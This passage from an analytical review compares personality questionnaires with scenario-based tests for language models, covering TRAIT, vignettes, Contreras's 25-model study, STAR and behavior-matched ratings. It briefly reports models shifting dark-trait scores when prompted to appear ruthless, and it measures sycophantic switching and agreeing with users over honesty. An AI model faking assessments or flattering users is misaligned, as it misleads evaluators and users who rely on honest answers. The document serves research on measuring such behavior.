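Li, Huang and colleagues gave their nine models a second test of five vignettes, one for each Big Five trait. A vignette is a short description of a situation, followed by an open question. In the agreeableness vignette, a housemate has used leftover paint to repaint the respondent's bedroom without asking. The model has to describe, as realistically as possible, how it would feel and what it would do. In the extraversion vignette, the respondent is waiting for a friend at a party full of strangers. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each rate every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matches a description of the trait, and the score is the average of the two ratings.

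| Trait | Average on the BFI (1–5) | Average on the vignette (1–5) | Models higher on the vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.14 | 4.33 | 4 of 9 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.11 | 5.00 | 9 of 9 |
| Extraversion | 3.15 | 4.17 | 8 of 9 |
| Neuroticism | 2.26 | 1.94 | 4 of 9 |
| Openness | 3.51 | 4.50 | 9 of 9 |

(These averages follow from the scores of the individual models. The paper prints slightly higher vignette averages for neuroticism and openness, 2.11 and 4.61, which don't match its own list of scores.)

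The paper's main example is Mixtral-8x7B, which scored 2.14 for extraversion on the BFI and, according to the text, 5 on the vignette. The detailed results list a vignette score of 4.0 with the ordinary prompt and 5.0 only after a prompt that assigned an extraverted personality. The 4.0 is probably the right figure, because the printed average for all nine models, 4.17, is correct only if Mixtral scored 4.0. Even with a score of 4.0, the model looks introverted on the questionnaire and extraverted in the vignette.

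GPT-4's extraversion score is higher on the vignette than on the BFI questionnaire, but lower on TRAIT. On a common scale, it scores 87.5 on the vignette, 62.5 on the BFI and 35 on TRAIT. The vignette and TRAIT both use scenarios, so the difference in levels can't simply result from replacing statements with scenarios. It depends on which scenarios are used and what the model has to do with them.

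Li, Huang and colleagues suggest a parallel with people, who may give socially desirable answers on rating scales and more nuanced ones to open questions. That explanation doesn't fit Mixtral very well, because people usually consider being outgoing more desirable than being reserved, so a model giving socially desirable answers should have scored higher on the BFI.

Differences between the tasks seem a better explanation. Being sociable at the party has no downside and is the obvious way to cope, while the outgoing option in many TRAIT items has drawbacks. The model's role also differs. TRAIT usually casts it as an adviser, and the BFI prompt addresses it as an assistant, which has no social life to report. The vignette prompt forbids answers that begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot", so the model has to write as if it were a guest at the party. TRAIT also offers two low options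 for every two high ones, whereas a model answering an open question has to come up with a low-scoring response, such as finding a quiet corner, by itself.

Li, Huang and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations, and one vignette per trait is very little evidence. A vignette about a different party, or about a work deadline, might have produced a different trait level. The two raters agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But this shows only that they read the answers in the same way, and both raters were also among the nine models tested.

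### Why the two scales are hard to compare

Even with perfectly matched items, a TRAIT score of 70 and a rescaled self-rating of 70 would not mean the same thing, because TRAIT's standard scoring ignores the strength of a preference. A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model's leaning toward the high options varies from one situation to the next along a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*, where zero means no preference. The expected score is then

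TRAIT score = 100 × Φ(*m* ÷ *s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the average leaning is half the standard deviation, the score is 69. If the average stays the same but the leaning varies half as much, the score rises to 84, and with a quarter of the variation it reaches 98. A Likert average of the same leanings would be identical in all three cases, provided that no answer ran into the end of the scale. A high TRAIT score can therefore come from a strong leaning or from a weak but very steady one.

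For extraversion, the leaning varies from situation to situation. Lee and colleagues counted how often eight models, some of them base models, chose the high option across the five situations for each personality description. The models chose it two or three times out of five for 53.1 percent of the extraversion descriptions, and chose the same way every time for only 13.9 percent. A model that picked the high option at random 35 percent of the time would produce about 52 and 12 percent. GPT-4's score of 35 therefore probably reflects an outgoing option that was better advice in some situations and worse in others, rather than a constant mild introversion.

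Likert averages lose a different kind of information, because an average near 3 can come from neutral answers throughout or from strong answers in both directions. In Li, Huang and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 have fairly similar openness averages, 3.10 and 3.40, but the standard deviations of their answers are 0.30 and 1.50. Mistral was almost always neutral, while GPT-4 agreed strongly with some statements and disagreed strongly with others. TRAIT has no neutral option, so a model that answers neutrally on the BFI still has to choose a side in every situation.

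Questionnaire scores can also be compared with human averages. GPT-4's self-rated extraversion of 62.5 on the BFI is about average for a person. Lee and colleagues gave TRAIT only to language models, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's score of 35 is low by human standards. If people giving advice in the same thousand situations also chose the outgoing option about a third of the time, GPT-4 would be average on TRAIT too. Testing a few hundred people on a sample of TRAIT's items would settle this better than any conversion formula.

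### Scores at the ends of the scale

Agreement is least informative where almost every model gets the same score, because such scores don't distinguish between the models. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024, chose no psychopathic options with any of the three prompts, and GPT-4 chose them about three times in a thousand. Any decent adviser would also score low on the trait. A test of whether a model can recognize callous advice would give the same result, so these scores can't show that TRAIT and the SD-3 measure psychopathy in particular.

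The conscientiousness vignette has the same problem at the top of the scale. It describes a strange smell and mist in a corridor, and leaving the building and calling the emergency services counts as highly conscientious. All nine models scored 5, and ChatGPT scored 5 even after a prompt that described it as the opposite of conscientious.

Newer models show a similar pattern on TRAIT's dark traits. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3. In the baseline condition, they told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The paper calls this condition "self-assessment", but the models chose between TRAIT's options rather than rating themselves. Machiavellianism had the highest median score, narcissism had a lower one, and most psychopathy scores were close to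 zero. There were a few high outliers, and Mistral Large 3 scored relatively high on psychopathy.

Despite these low scores, most of the models can choose the dark options. They raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores by more than 70 points when a prompt told them to appear ruthless in an assessment for a senior leadership job. Popa and colleagues suggest that floor effects may help explain why psychopathy scores responded less evenly than the other two traits to prompts that only hinted at an incentive. They did not give the models the SD-3, so it is unknown whether newer models still rate themselves near the human average for narcissism while almost never recommending a narcissistic action.

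Even fewer Big Five figures have been published for newer models. The scenario items that Contreras used, five for each trait, measure chatbot traits such as verbosity, not the Big Five. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) collected 27 answers to each BFI statement from 12 open models, but compared the self-ratings with behavior in other tasks, not with scenario scores for the same five traits. There is therefore no published figure yet for a current model to compare with the 27-point gap in GPT-4's extraversion.

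## Whether the two kinds of test rank models alike

The two tests can give a model different scores, as with GPT-4's 27-point gap on extraversion, and still rank models in the same order. The most direct evidence on ranking comes from Contreras, who gave 25 models both rated statements and scenario items. Across 12 dimensions of behavior, the two formats had an average correlation of −.067, compared with the usual correlation of about .5 in people.

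### The comparison across 25 models

The models included the leading ones of March 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras compared them on 12 dimensions that cover habits researchers had already documented in chatbots, rather than on the Big Five.

| Dimension | A high score means |
|---|---|
| Social alignment | agreeing with users instead of disagreeing honestly |
| Compliance vs. autonomy | treating instructions as fixed |
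| Epistemic confidence | stating answers with certainty when the question is ambiguous |
| Refusal sensitivity | declining requests readily |
| Verbosity | adding detail that the user didn't ask for |
| Hedging | qualifying and softening claims |
| Creativity vs. convention | originality |
| Catastrophizing | amplifying risks and worst cases |
| Apologetic tendency | frequent, long apologies |
| Proactive initiative | volunteering more than the request calls for |
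| Warmth and rapport | an enthusiastic, personal tone |
| Self-disclosure | sharing a perspective of its own |

Each dimension has 20 statements, about half of them reversed, and five scenarios. The model rates how well each statement describes its typical behavior from 1 to 5. One verbosity statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and a reversed one is "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question".

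A scenario item describes a user's request and offers four responses, scored from 1 to 4, that express the dimension in roughly equal steps. Where possible, the responses differ only in the part that expresses the dimension. In one item, all four begin with "Provide exactly three bullet points" and differ in what the model does next. The model picks the response it would most likely choose. Unlike TRAIT's standard scoring, this method keeps some information about how strongly each choice expresses the trait.

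Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation, with the scenario options randomly reordered. This gave 600 ratings and 150 scenario choices per model for each dimension. Contreras then correlated the two sets of scores across models and averaged the results.

### How much the average correlation rules out

A single correlation across 25 models is accurate only to within about .40, but an average of 12 correlations is more precise. If the dimensions were independent, the standard error of the average would be .20 ÷ √12, or about .06. The real uncertainty is greater because the dimensions overlap. For example, models that hedge a lot usually score low for epistemic confidence. Even if the 12 dimensions held only as much information as four independent ones, the standard error would be about .10. If the true average correlation were .35, the bottom of the normal range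 in people, an observed average of −.067 would then be very unlikely.

Contreras reports only the mean of the 12 correlations, so the tests could still agree on a few dimensions. But if the correlation were .50 on four dimensions, it would have to average −.35 on the other eight. The tests would then rank models in partly opposite orders on most dimensions, which would be at least as strange as the tests being unrelated.

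Five scenarios per dimension may also be too few. The usual way to estimate the effect of test length is the Spearman–Brown formula:

new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the original reliability and *k* is the new length as a fraction of the old. In Li and colleagues' test for people, the eight scenarios for openness to ideas had a reliability of .70. With five scenarios it would be about .59, and a correlation of .53 between the formats would fall only to about .49. A short test therefore can't explain the result by itself, unless scenario items correlate with each other much less in models than in people.

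The two kinds of test may rank models alike, with noise in the scores hiding the agreement. Contreras points out that each scenario is a single specific situation, so an answer reflects the situation as well as the trait, but gives no reliability for the scenario scores. In people, the average correlation between the formats was about .71 after correction for noise. If the same were true of models, and the rated statements had a reliability of .90, the scenario scores would have to be almost entirely noise, with a reliability of about .05, for noise to reduce the correlation to .15. If the reliability of the rated statements were only .30, a scenario reliability of .15 would be enough. Values this low do occur, since the BFI's extraversion scale had a reliability of .17 in these same models.

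### How reliable the self-ratings are

At first sight, the self-ratings seem far too reliable for the second possibility to be true. They barely change from run to run, and their internal consistency ranges from .93 to .97. They also differ between models. Scores for responsiveness, one of the traits that Contreras derived from the answers, ranged from 1.49 to 3.79 on the five-point scale.

But these reliabilities are for five new traits, while the comparison with the scenarios used the original 12 dimensions. Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items by how models' answers vary together, to sort 100 of the 240 statements into the new traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Statements from one dimension often ended up in different traits. Those written for verbosity, for example, are spread over responsiveness, deference and the new verbosity trait.

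The compliance dimension shows how this can affect a score. Seven of its 20 statements went into responsiveness. Four describe a compliant model, such as one that does things the user's way without comment. The other three describe the opposite and are reverse-scored, such as "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". The two groups contradict each other, yet models that agreed with some of the seven statements tended to agree with the rest. After reverse-scoring, a model that answers 5 to all seven averages 3.3 for compliance and one that answers 1 to all seven averages 2.7, so opposite answers give nearly the same score. If other dimensions work like this, the self-ratings used in the comparison may be much less reliable than .90.

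The five new traits have the opposite problem, because all the statements for a given trait are scored in the same direction. The scoring key reverses all 29 statements for responsiveness and all 26 for deference, and none for the other three traits. A model that strongly agreed with all 100 statements would get 5 for guardedness, boldness and verbosity and 1 for responsiveness and deference. Each score therefore depends on how readily the model agrees with that trait's statements, and no oppositely scored items offset a general tendency to agree (acquiescence). All 25 models, for instance, score very low on deference because they strongly agree with statements such as one about re-examining the evidence when a user objects.

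A general habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation, because it would have produced one trait instead of five, and many of the statements within a trait resemble each other in content. But such a habit would be as stable from run to run as a real trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff tested 56 instruction-tuned models with self-reports and behavioral tasks, and found evidence of such habits. Differences between the models came mainly from a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one labeled option, whatever the item was about.

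A model's preference for certain response options could make the two formats disagree. Shuffling the scenario options cancels a preference for a particular label, so such a preference should have little effect on the scenario scores. A preference for one end of the rating scale cancels only if direct and reversed statements are evenly balanced. If the self-ratings partly measure how a model uses the scale, we shouldn't expect scenario scores to agree with them, however good the scenarios are. The high stability of the self-ratings is evidence against random noise as an explanation for any disagreement, at least for the five traits, but it doesn't show that the self-ratings rank the models correctly.

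### What kind of scenarios they were

The scenarios in this study are also a form of self-report, because the model predicts which response it would give rather than responding to the user in the scenario. The instructions tell it that there are no correct or incorrect answers. Contreras therefore describes the result as a disagreement between two self-report formats, and suggests that models answer them by different processes.

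Both tests are self-reports, which makes the low correlation between them harder to explain, because two self-reports should have more in common than a self-report and an observation of behavior. Scenario tests for people also ask what the respondent would do, and their scores agree fairly well with questionnaire scores. If a model had a single, stable picture of itself as verbose, it should score as verbose on both tests.

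The result is also limited evidence about TRAIT, whose items mostly ask for advice rather than for a prediction of the model's own response. Picking an option on an advice item is a simplified version of what a model usually does, while predicting its own response requires some information about itself. Scores on advice items could therefore agree with self-ratings more or less closely than scores on prediction items do.

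The two studies also wrote their items differently. Lee and colleagues derived every TRAIT scenario from a statement in the BFI or the SD-3. In the study of 25 models, the statements and scenarios for a dimension share only a general definition, such as "Qualifying and softening claims", so the five scenarios could easily cover a different part of it from the 20 statements. The near-zero correlation is strong evidence that scenario items and rated statements aren't interchangeable in general, but weaker evidence about a scenario battery that closely follows its source questionnaire.

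### Self-ratings and free behavior

When two tests rank models differently, an outside criterion can show which test is closer to the truth. To get one, Contreras gave the models 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users, four for each of the five new traits. In one prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive dry-aged ribeye for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, so the model can defer or object. Another asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can answer briefly or at length. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 2,500 samples.

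A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these samples, giving 906 ratings. They judged each answer on five statements, such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for". Three language models rated all 2,500 samples on the same statements, and none judged models from its own developer. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models. The corrected values adjust for the unreliability of both measures.

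| Trait | Self-ratings and people's ratings | The same, corrected | People's and LLM judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | – | .51 |

The last column shows that the models behaved differently in ways that both people and LLM judges could detect. The self-ratings mostly did not match those differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it the second most guarded of the 25. The 95 percent interval for the average of .09 runs from −.07 to .18, so a strong overall relationship is very unlikely, although the figures for single traits are accurate only to within about .4.

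An earlier version of the paper gave an average of −.01 and a correlation of −.39 for boldness, which suggested that models with higher self-ratings for originality were less original. Contreras later found that the analysis had combined statements that should have been scored in opposite directions. The corrected figures no longer show this reversal. The average correlation between the formats is −.067 in both versions.

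### Verbosity as a partial exception

Verbosity is the only trait with a sizable correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings. Agreement is also highest for verbosity when Contreras analyzes each prompt separately. The correlation is positive for 13 of the 20 prompts and averages .22. A habit like adding caveats is easy to observe, so it would make sense for models to describe it more accurately.

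But the evidence depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that rated itself 3.7 standard deviations below the average for verbosity. People also rated its answers the least verbose. Recalculating the correlation from the rounded per-model scores in the paper's appendix gives about .35 for all 25 models, compared with the reported .40. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the recalculated correlation falls to about .11. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from .20 to .47.

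Self-rated verbosity also correlated only weakly (.12) with the number of words a model wrote. It correlated somewhat more strongly (.35) with the number of offers of further help, such as "would you like" or "let me know". This fits the scale's content, since many of its statements concern preambles, disclaimers and closing offers, which can make an answer feel padded without adding many words.

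The LLM judges' verbosity ratings followed word count more closely than people's ratings did, with correlations of .87 and .44. For responsiveness, the judges' ratings correlated .53 with the models' self-ratings, while people's ratings correlated .18. This second difference is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it is a reason for caution about studies that check a personality test only against LLM judges. The judges' ratings and the models' self-ratings may both reflect the same idea of how a good assistant sounds.

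### Whether scenario scores would do better

Contreras compared only the rated statements with free behavior and left the scenario items out of all later analyses, so we can't tell from the study whether the scenario ranking is better than the self-rated one. We can't infer this from the other correlations either. Because self-ratings are almost unrelated both to scenario scores and to people's ratings, the correlation between scenario scores and people's ratings could be nearly anything. The scenarios might rank models much as people do or be as uninformative as the self-ratings.

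The published data include the scenario answers, so a first check against the human ratings would be fairly easy. Verbosity and refusal sensitivity would be good dimensions to start with, because they correspond most closely to traits that people rated. With five scenarios per dimension, 25 models and noisy human ratings, only a strong relationship would be detectable. Even a perfect test of verbosity would be expected to correlate with the human ratings at only about .56.

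Other studies are related but don't answer this question. *The Personality Illusion* found that self-reported traits don't reliably predict behavior, which agrees with the results above, but it didn't test scenario scores. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compares self-report tests of sexism, racism and morality with how models behave in use. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) does use scenarios. It gives simulated personas 30 multiple-choice situations and 18 open-ended prompts, and an LLM judge scores the open-ended answers. But it compares personas rather than models, and in the open-ended answers the personas recount what they did, so these are still reports of behavior.

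One objection to all such comparisons is that broad traits are poor predictors of specific behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that the Big Five predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people. It therefore compares Big Five questionnaires with questions about the intention to do one particular thing, using 11 models and four behavioral tasks. It also varies whether the self-report and the behavior occur in the same conversation, since a model in a new conversation has no earlier answer to be consistent with. Both points apply to the study of 25 models, which used a new conversation for every item. But the statements in that study were already fairly specific. One, for example, was about giving more background than users ask for, which responses to the prompts could show directly, and the match was still modest.

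A better test of scenarios might have the model act them out. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) uses both prediction and acting out. In one condition, the model sees the exact test item and predicts its own outcome. In another, a second model turns a general description of the situation into a script of up to five user turns. The model under test plays through the conversation, and a grader records whether it took the action in question. For verbosity, the first method would be to ask a model whether it would add unrequested detail, and the second would be to count how often it did. The scenario items in Contreras's study are closer to the first.

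### Rankings on the BFI, the SD-3 and TRAIT

No one appears to have published a correlation across models between scores on the BFI or SD-3 and scores on TRAIT or any other scenario-based test of the Big Five or Dark Triad. Lee and colleagues gave TRAIT and the BFI to the same models, so they had the data to calculate one for the Big Five, but they compared average levels instead. The correlations they published are between TRAIT scores and the models' results on performance benchmarks.

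Combining scores from separate studies doesn't show whether the two kinds of test rank models alike. Only four models appear in both TRAIT and the questionnaire study by Li, Huang and colleagues. Three of them tie on extraversion in the questionnaire because of their neutral answers, which leaves almost no ranking on that trait to compare with TRAIT's.

*Measure what Matters* correlates scenario scores with HEXACO questionnaire scores across 1,504 personas in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. This shows whether the tests agree on assigned personalities, not on differences between models. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on traits such as empathy and assertiveness, and found that the models' self-ratings poorly predicted the advice they gave.

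## Scenarios written from the same statements the model rates

Self-ratings may fail to predict behavior because the trait is too broad. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the correlation between a broad trait and one specific behavior rarely exceeds about .20, even in people. For example, an outgoing person may skip a party because of a cold.

Breadth matters less for a battery with many situations, because the peculiarities of single situations partly cancel out. If one choice correlates *r* with the trait, and the choices correlate *c* with each other, the average of *n* choices correlates with the trait at

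*r* × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × *c*)

If each choice correlates .20 with the trait (*r*) and .10 with each other choice (*c*), the average of eight choices correlates .43 with the trait and the average of twenty correlates .53. Scenario tests in people achieve roughly the same. But averaging only helps if the situations and the questionnaire are about the same thing. In Contreras's study, the two shared only a general definition. A fairer test would use situations written to match the questionnaire's statements.

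### One situation for each statement

Ai, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, using 180 statements from two Big Five questionnaires and a popular online test of personality types. For each statement, 16 people described a situation from their own lives, with one action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. The researchers condensed these into one situation per statement, and ten reviewers checked that each situation matched its statement.

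Respondents rated each statement from 1 to 7, then rated each situation from 1 (the first action applies completely) to 7 (the second action applies completely). Ai and colleagues started with 12 models and kept five. They excluded five for giving invalid answers, such as the same number throughout, and two for answering the questionnaire less consistently than any of the people tested. For each remaining model, they correlated the 180 statement ratings with the 180 situation ratings. The correlation measures how similarly the two sets of ratings order the statements within one model, not how similarly they rank the models.

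The average Spearman correlation was .22 for the models and .78 for 16 human respondents. The models differed widely. GPT-4 reached .56, ChatGLM3 and GPT-3.5 were near .2, and two versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot, were below .1. The lowest human value was .66. Ai and colleagues also counted how often the two ratings were within one point of each other, which was 57 percent of the time for models and 85 percent for people. On this measure GPT-4, at 79 percent, did better than the least consistent person, at 74 percent. (Two unrelated ratings spread evenly over the scale would be this close 39 percent of the time.)

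The human figure of .78 isn't comparable with the usual correlation of .5 between questionnaires and scenario tests, because it compares statements within a person, while the usual correlation compares people with each other. Most people deny shirking their duties and most would own up to a mistake, so much of the agreement comes from ordinary good manners. Many of the situations also barely differ from their statements. "You waste your time" became a choice, "in everyday life", between using time productively and spending it on meaningless activities. When a small model from 2023 gives answers that don't match to two versions of the same sentence, it is most likely because it answers such questions erratically.

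People look much less consistent when the scenarios match the questionnaire less closely. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares a questionnaire on ten basic human values with choices in scenarios built around those values, and finds weak correspondence in both people and language models. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) matches the two more closely. Each of six models states whether it agrees with a value in a given country and on a given topic, then selects an action related to that value. In one example, a model disagrees with "social power" in a scenario about health in Nigeria but selects the action that supports it. The gap between stated values and selected actions varies with the value, the culture and the topic.

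### From a questionnaire statement to a request for advice

Taubenfeld and colleagues built a larger matched test in which models write their own answers. They chose four traits from a framework for emotional intelligence: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They collected 332 statements from public questionnaires on these traits and kept 260 after removing duplicates and filler questions.

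The researchers then turned the statements into descriptions of how a chatbot gives advice. "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that anyone who is upset with another person should try to see things from that person's side. This avoids asking a model about feelings and clarifies whose side to consider. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. The original statement could describe a model that takes the user's side and recommends sleep, or one that takes the friend's side and recommends helping. The reworded statement makes clear that the user should consider the friend.

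Some statements can't be turned into advice because they describe a reflex ("I sweat when anxious") or an ability ("I can tell if people are lying"). The first version of the paper, from February 2026, kept 161 statements and 2,357 scenarios. A revised version from September, which calls the method STAR, kept 155 statements and 2,262 scenarios. The details below follow the revised version.

Gemini 3, a Google model, wrote 16 scenarios for each statement. In each scenario, a user asks for advice on a choice between an action that supports the statement and one that opposes it. The researchers kept a scenario only if three raters agreed that the dilemma was genuine and that the actions were clear evidence for and against the statement. This removed 8 percent of the scenarios. To check that the raters were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and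 the raters rejected 87 percent of them.

This check is stricter than the one on TRAIT, which covered only a small sample of items. The rewording also removes TRAIT's mismatch between self-description and advice, because the statement and the scenario both concern the advice the model gives.

### The trait-positive rate

The instructions to raters illustrate the scoring with the statement "I recommend that a person should be future oriented". In the scenario, a user has enough savings either to maximize retirement contributions for a few years or to spend a year traveling. Investing the money supports the statement and taking the trip opposes it. In the study, putting the present before the future counts as a sign of impulsiveness, so taking the trip expresses the trait.

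The model sees only the user's message and an instruction to commit to one course of action. It answers 20 times in its own words, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, decides which of the two actions each answer recommends. (The researchers checked 100 of these decisions by hand and agreed with all of them.) The trait-positive rate, or TPR, is then

TPR = 100 × (answers that recommend the action expressing the trait) ÷ (all answers)

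If the model recommends the trip in 14 of 20 answers, its TPR for this scenario is 70 percent. The model's scenario score for a trait is its average TPR over all the scenarios for that trait.

The model also rates its agreement, from 1 to 7, with the same statements used to write the scenarios. Scores are reversed for statements that describe the low end of a trait. For example, "I recommend that a person should be future oriented" describes low impulsiveness, so an answer of 6 counts as 2. The model's self-rating for a trait is its average score across all the statements for that trait.

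The TPR was also calculated for people. For each scenario, ten raters from a pool of 550 chose the better action, and a neutral answer counted as half a vote for each side. If four raters prefer the trip, four prefer investing and two are neutral, the human TPR is 50 percent.

### Low self-ratings and impulsive advice

The 25 models ranged from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 down to open models with about a billion parameters or fewer. All of them rated themselves below 4, the midpoint of the scale, on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

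Taubenfeld and colleagues also report that self-ratings often did not predict which models scored higher than others in the scenarios for the same trait. Within each model, the statements it endorsed most strongly were not consistently those whose scenarios had the highest scores, and for several traits the relation was negative. The researchers advise against reading much into the negative slopes, which they treat as a sign that there is no dependable relation.

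For this comparison they used only scenarios on which people were divided, with less than 70 percent agreement, because some situations have an obviously better answer. For example, a model that generally recommends seeing the other person's side may still advise against it when that person's view is harmful. That answer would show that the model understood the situation and shouldn't count as contradicting its self-rating. When people are divided, the model's own habits can influence its answer more.

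The relation was even weaker when the researchers included all the scenarios, as their reasoning predicts, so the filter did not create the disagreement. But the filter does discard some of the most striking behavior. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters said to wait, while Grok 4's response was to book it. The filtered comparison leaves out this clear case of impulsive advice because the raters agreed about it.

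### Why 50 percent isn't a neutral score

A self-rating below 4 and a TPR above 50 percent do not necessarily contradict each other, because the midpoints of the two scales are not equivalent. A 4 on the questionnaire means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with a general description. A TPR depends on how attractive the scenario's writer makes each action.

Gemini's instructions specified whether people should prefer the supporting action, prefer the opposing one, or be split in each scenario. They also required both actions to be plausible, with pressures such as convenience or personal gain favoring the less popular one. The raters' votes replaced these targets as the final labels, but the targets had already shaped the stories. Across all scenarios, people chose the impulsive action about 42 percent of the time and the assertive one about 49 percent.

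In the filtered scenarios, the human TPR is always between 30 and 70 percent, so people will average somewhere near 50. A model that averages 60 percent is probably a little more impulsive in its advice than the raters were. This comparison with people is meaningful, but it doesn't contradict the model's self-rating, because people who rightly describe themselves as careful might also choose the quicker option in half of these dilemmas. The study reports no self-ratings from the raters, so we don't know how people who rate themselves low on impulsiveness would have answered.

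The way the scenarios were steered is a bigger problem for comparing statements within one model. To make a real dilemma out of a statement that nearly everybody endorses, such as one about thinking before acting, the writer has to supply unusually good reasons for acting at once. A less popular statement needs weaker reasons on the other side. After filtering, people are about evenly split on the scenarios for both statements, however differently they would rate the statements themselves. A model with the same judgment as the raters would then show almost no relation between its ratings and its choices, even if it were consistent.

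Including all the scenarios doesn't fully solve this problem, since Gemini wrote toward different targets for the same statement. The problem may also help explain why the human correlation was so high in the study by Ai and colleagues, whose scenario writers weren't told to make the two actions equally tempting. It doesn't affect the ranking of models, because every model faces the same scenarios, and a scenario that makes the impulsive option attractive raises all their scores.

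### How weak the relation between rankings is

The ranking result is therefore more informative, but Taubenfeld and colleagues present it mainly in plots and words, without correlation coefficients. With 25 models, a true correlation of .3 would often show no visible trend in a plot. The plots make a strong relation unlikely, but readers can't use them to tell a modest one from none. Because the dataset and code are public, anyone could rerun the models and calculate the coefficients.

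The models also gave very similar advice, which makes them hard to rank. The September version compares one answer from each of ten models, all from different model series. Even on scenarios where people were evenly split, an average of at least 83 percent of these answers recommended the same action. If each model had chosen by coin flip, the average would be about 62 percent. Much of the difference between models' average scores therefore comes from a minority of scenarios. In an earlier account for a general audience on Google's research site, Taubenfeld and colleagues emphasize that frontier models lean in different directions on divided scenarios. Both findings can be true, but differences that rest on fewer scenarios are less reliable.

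Repeated answers from a single model agreed even more often, over 90 percent of the time on average. The TPR for one scenario is therefore usually close to 0 or 100, and the average over many scenarios is much like TRAIT's score, which counts each situation as high or low. A statement has about 15 scenarios, so if a model's choices split evenly, its average for that statement has a standard error of about 13 points. The standard error would be larger with only the divided scenarios.

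Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often matched people's clear preferences at rates only slightly above chance, so their scenario scores may reflect a poor grasp of the dilemma more than a tendency to give one kind of advice. A plot of all 25 models mixes these small models with frontier models, for which the comparison is more interesting.

Requiring models to commit to an answer may also be a weakness. The prompt told them to recommend one action in two sentences, and without that instruction they tend to hedge. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare the prompt to a user who insists on a clear answer, which is realistic enough, but many users would get a discussion of both sides instead. When a model that would normally hedge has to pick an action, its choice may reflect little or no preference.

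Forced choices probably don't explain the weak relation, though. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the value preferences that models state with those their choices reveal, and varies whether the models can answer neutrally. Allowing neutral answers only for the stated preferences raised the correlation, because it filtered out weak preferences. Allowing them for the choices as well lowered it to near zero or below for many models. The Google study is closest to the first arrangement, since its rating scale has a midpoint but its scenarios force a recommendation. If the same pattern holds for traits, allowing neutral answers in the scenarios too would have made the agreement worse.

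In their paper, Taubenfeld and colleagues describe their results as rigorous evidence that self-reports can't forecast concrete behavior. Their milder account on Google's research site fits the evidence better. There, they refer only to potential limitations of self-reporting and say that settling the debate is beyond the scope of the work.

### Ratings of one specific behavior

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik and colleagues, June 2026), a reply to *The Personality Illusion*, matches ratings to behavior even more closely. It replaces that study's Big Five ratings with ratings based on the theory of planned behavior, which holds that the best predictor of whether a person will do a specific thing is their intention to do it. Intention depends on the person's attitude toward the behavior, the pressure they feel from others, and how much control they think they have.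 In people, intention correlates about .47 with behavior.

A questionnaire of this type names the behavior and the setting. Instead of asking whether the model is cautious in general, it asks for agreement with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" in a particular card game. The researchers paired such ratings with four tasks:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, where some win points and others lose them. Turning over more cards is riskier.
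- In a test of sycophancy, the model answers a moral dilemma, reads someone else's contrary opinion and answers again. The score is how often it switches.
- In a test of honesty, the model answers factual questions and gives its confidence twice, before and after reviewing its answer.
- In a test of implicit bias, the model associates words with social groups, and the score measures how far its associations follow stereotypes.

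Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, each about a different policy. For sycophancy, one version asked about judging independently and the other about deferring when uncertain. Eleven models took every version under 27 combinations of temperature (the randomness of the output), random seed and system prompt, which gives 54 observations per model and task. For each model, the researchers then correlated the ratings with a behavior score that measures how closely the model followed the policy in that version.

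They ran each task both in the same conversation as the questionnaire, so that the model's ratings were in its context during the task, and in a new conversation. The table shows the average correlations across models. The last column gives the highest correlation between the task and a Big Five trait that theory links to it, with positive values meaning the expected direction.

| Task | Specific rating | Same conversation | New conversation | Big Five, same conversation |
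|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | .67 | .53 | .07 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 | .06 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 | .06 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.03 |

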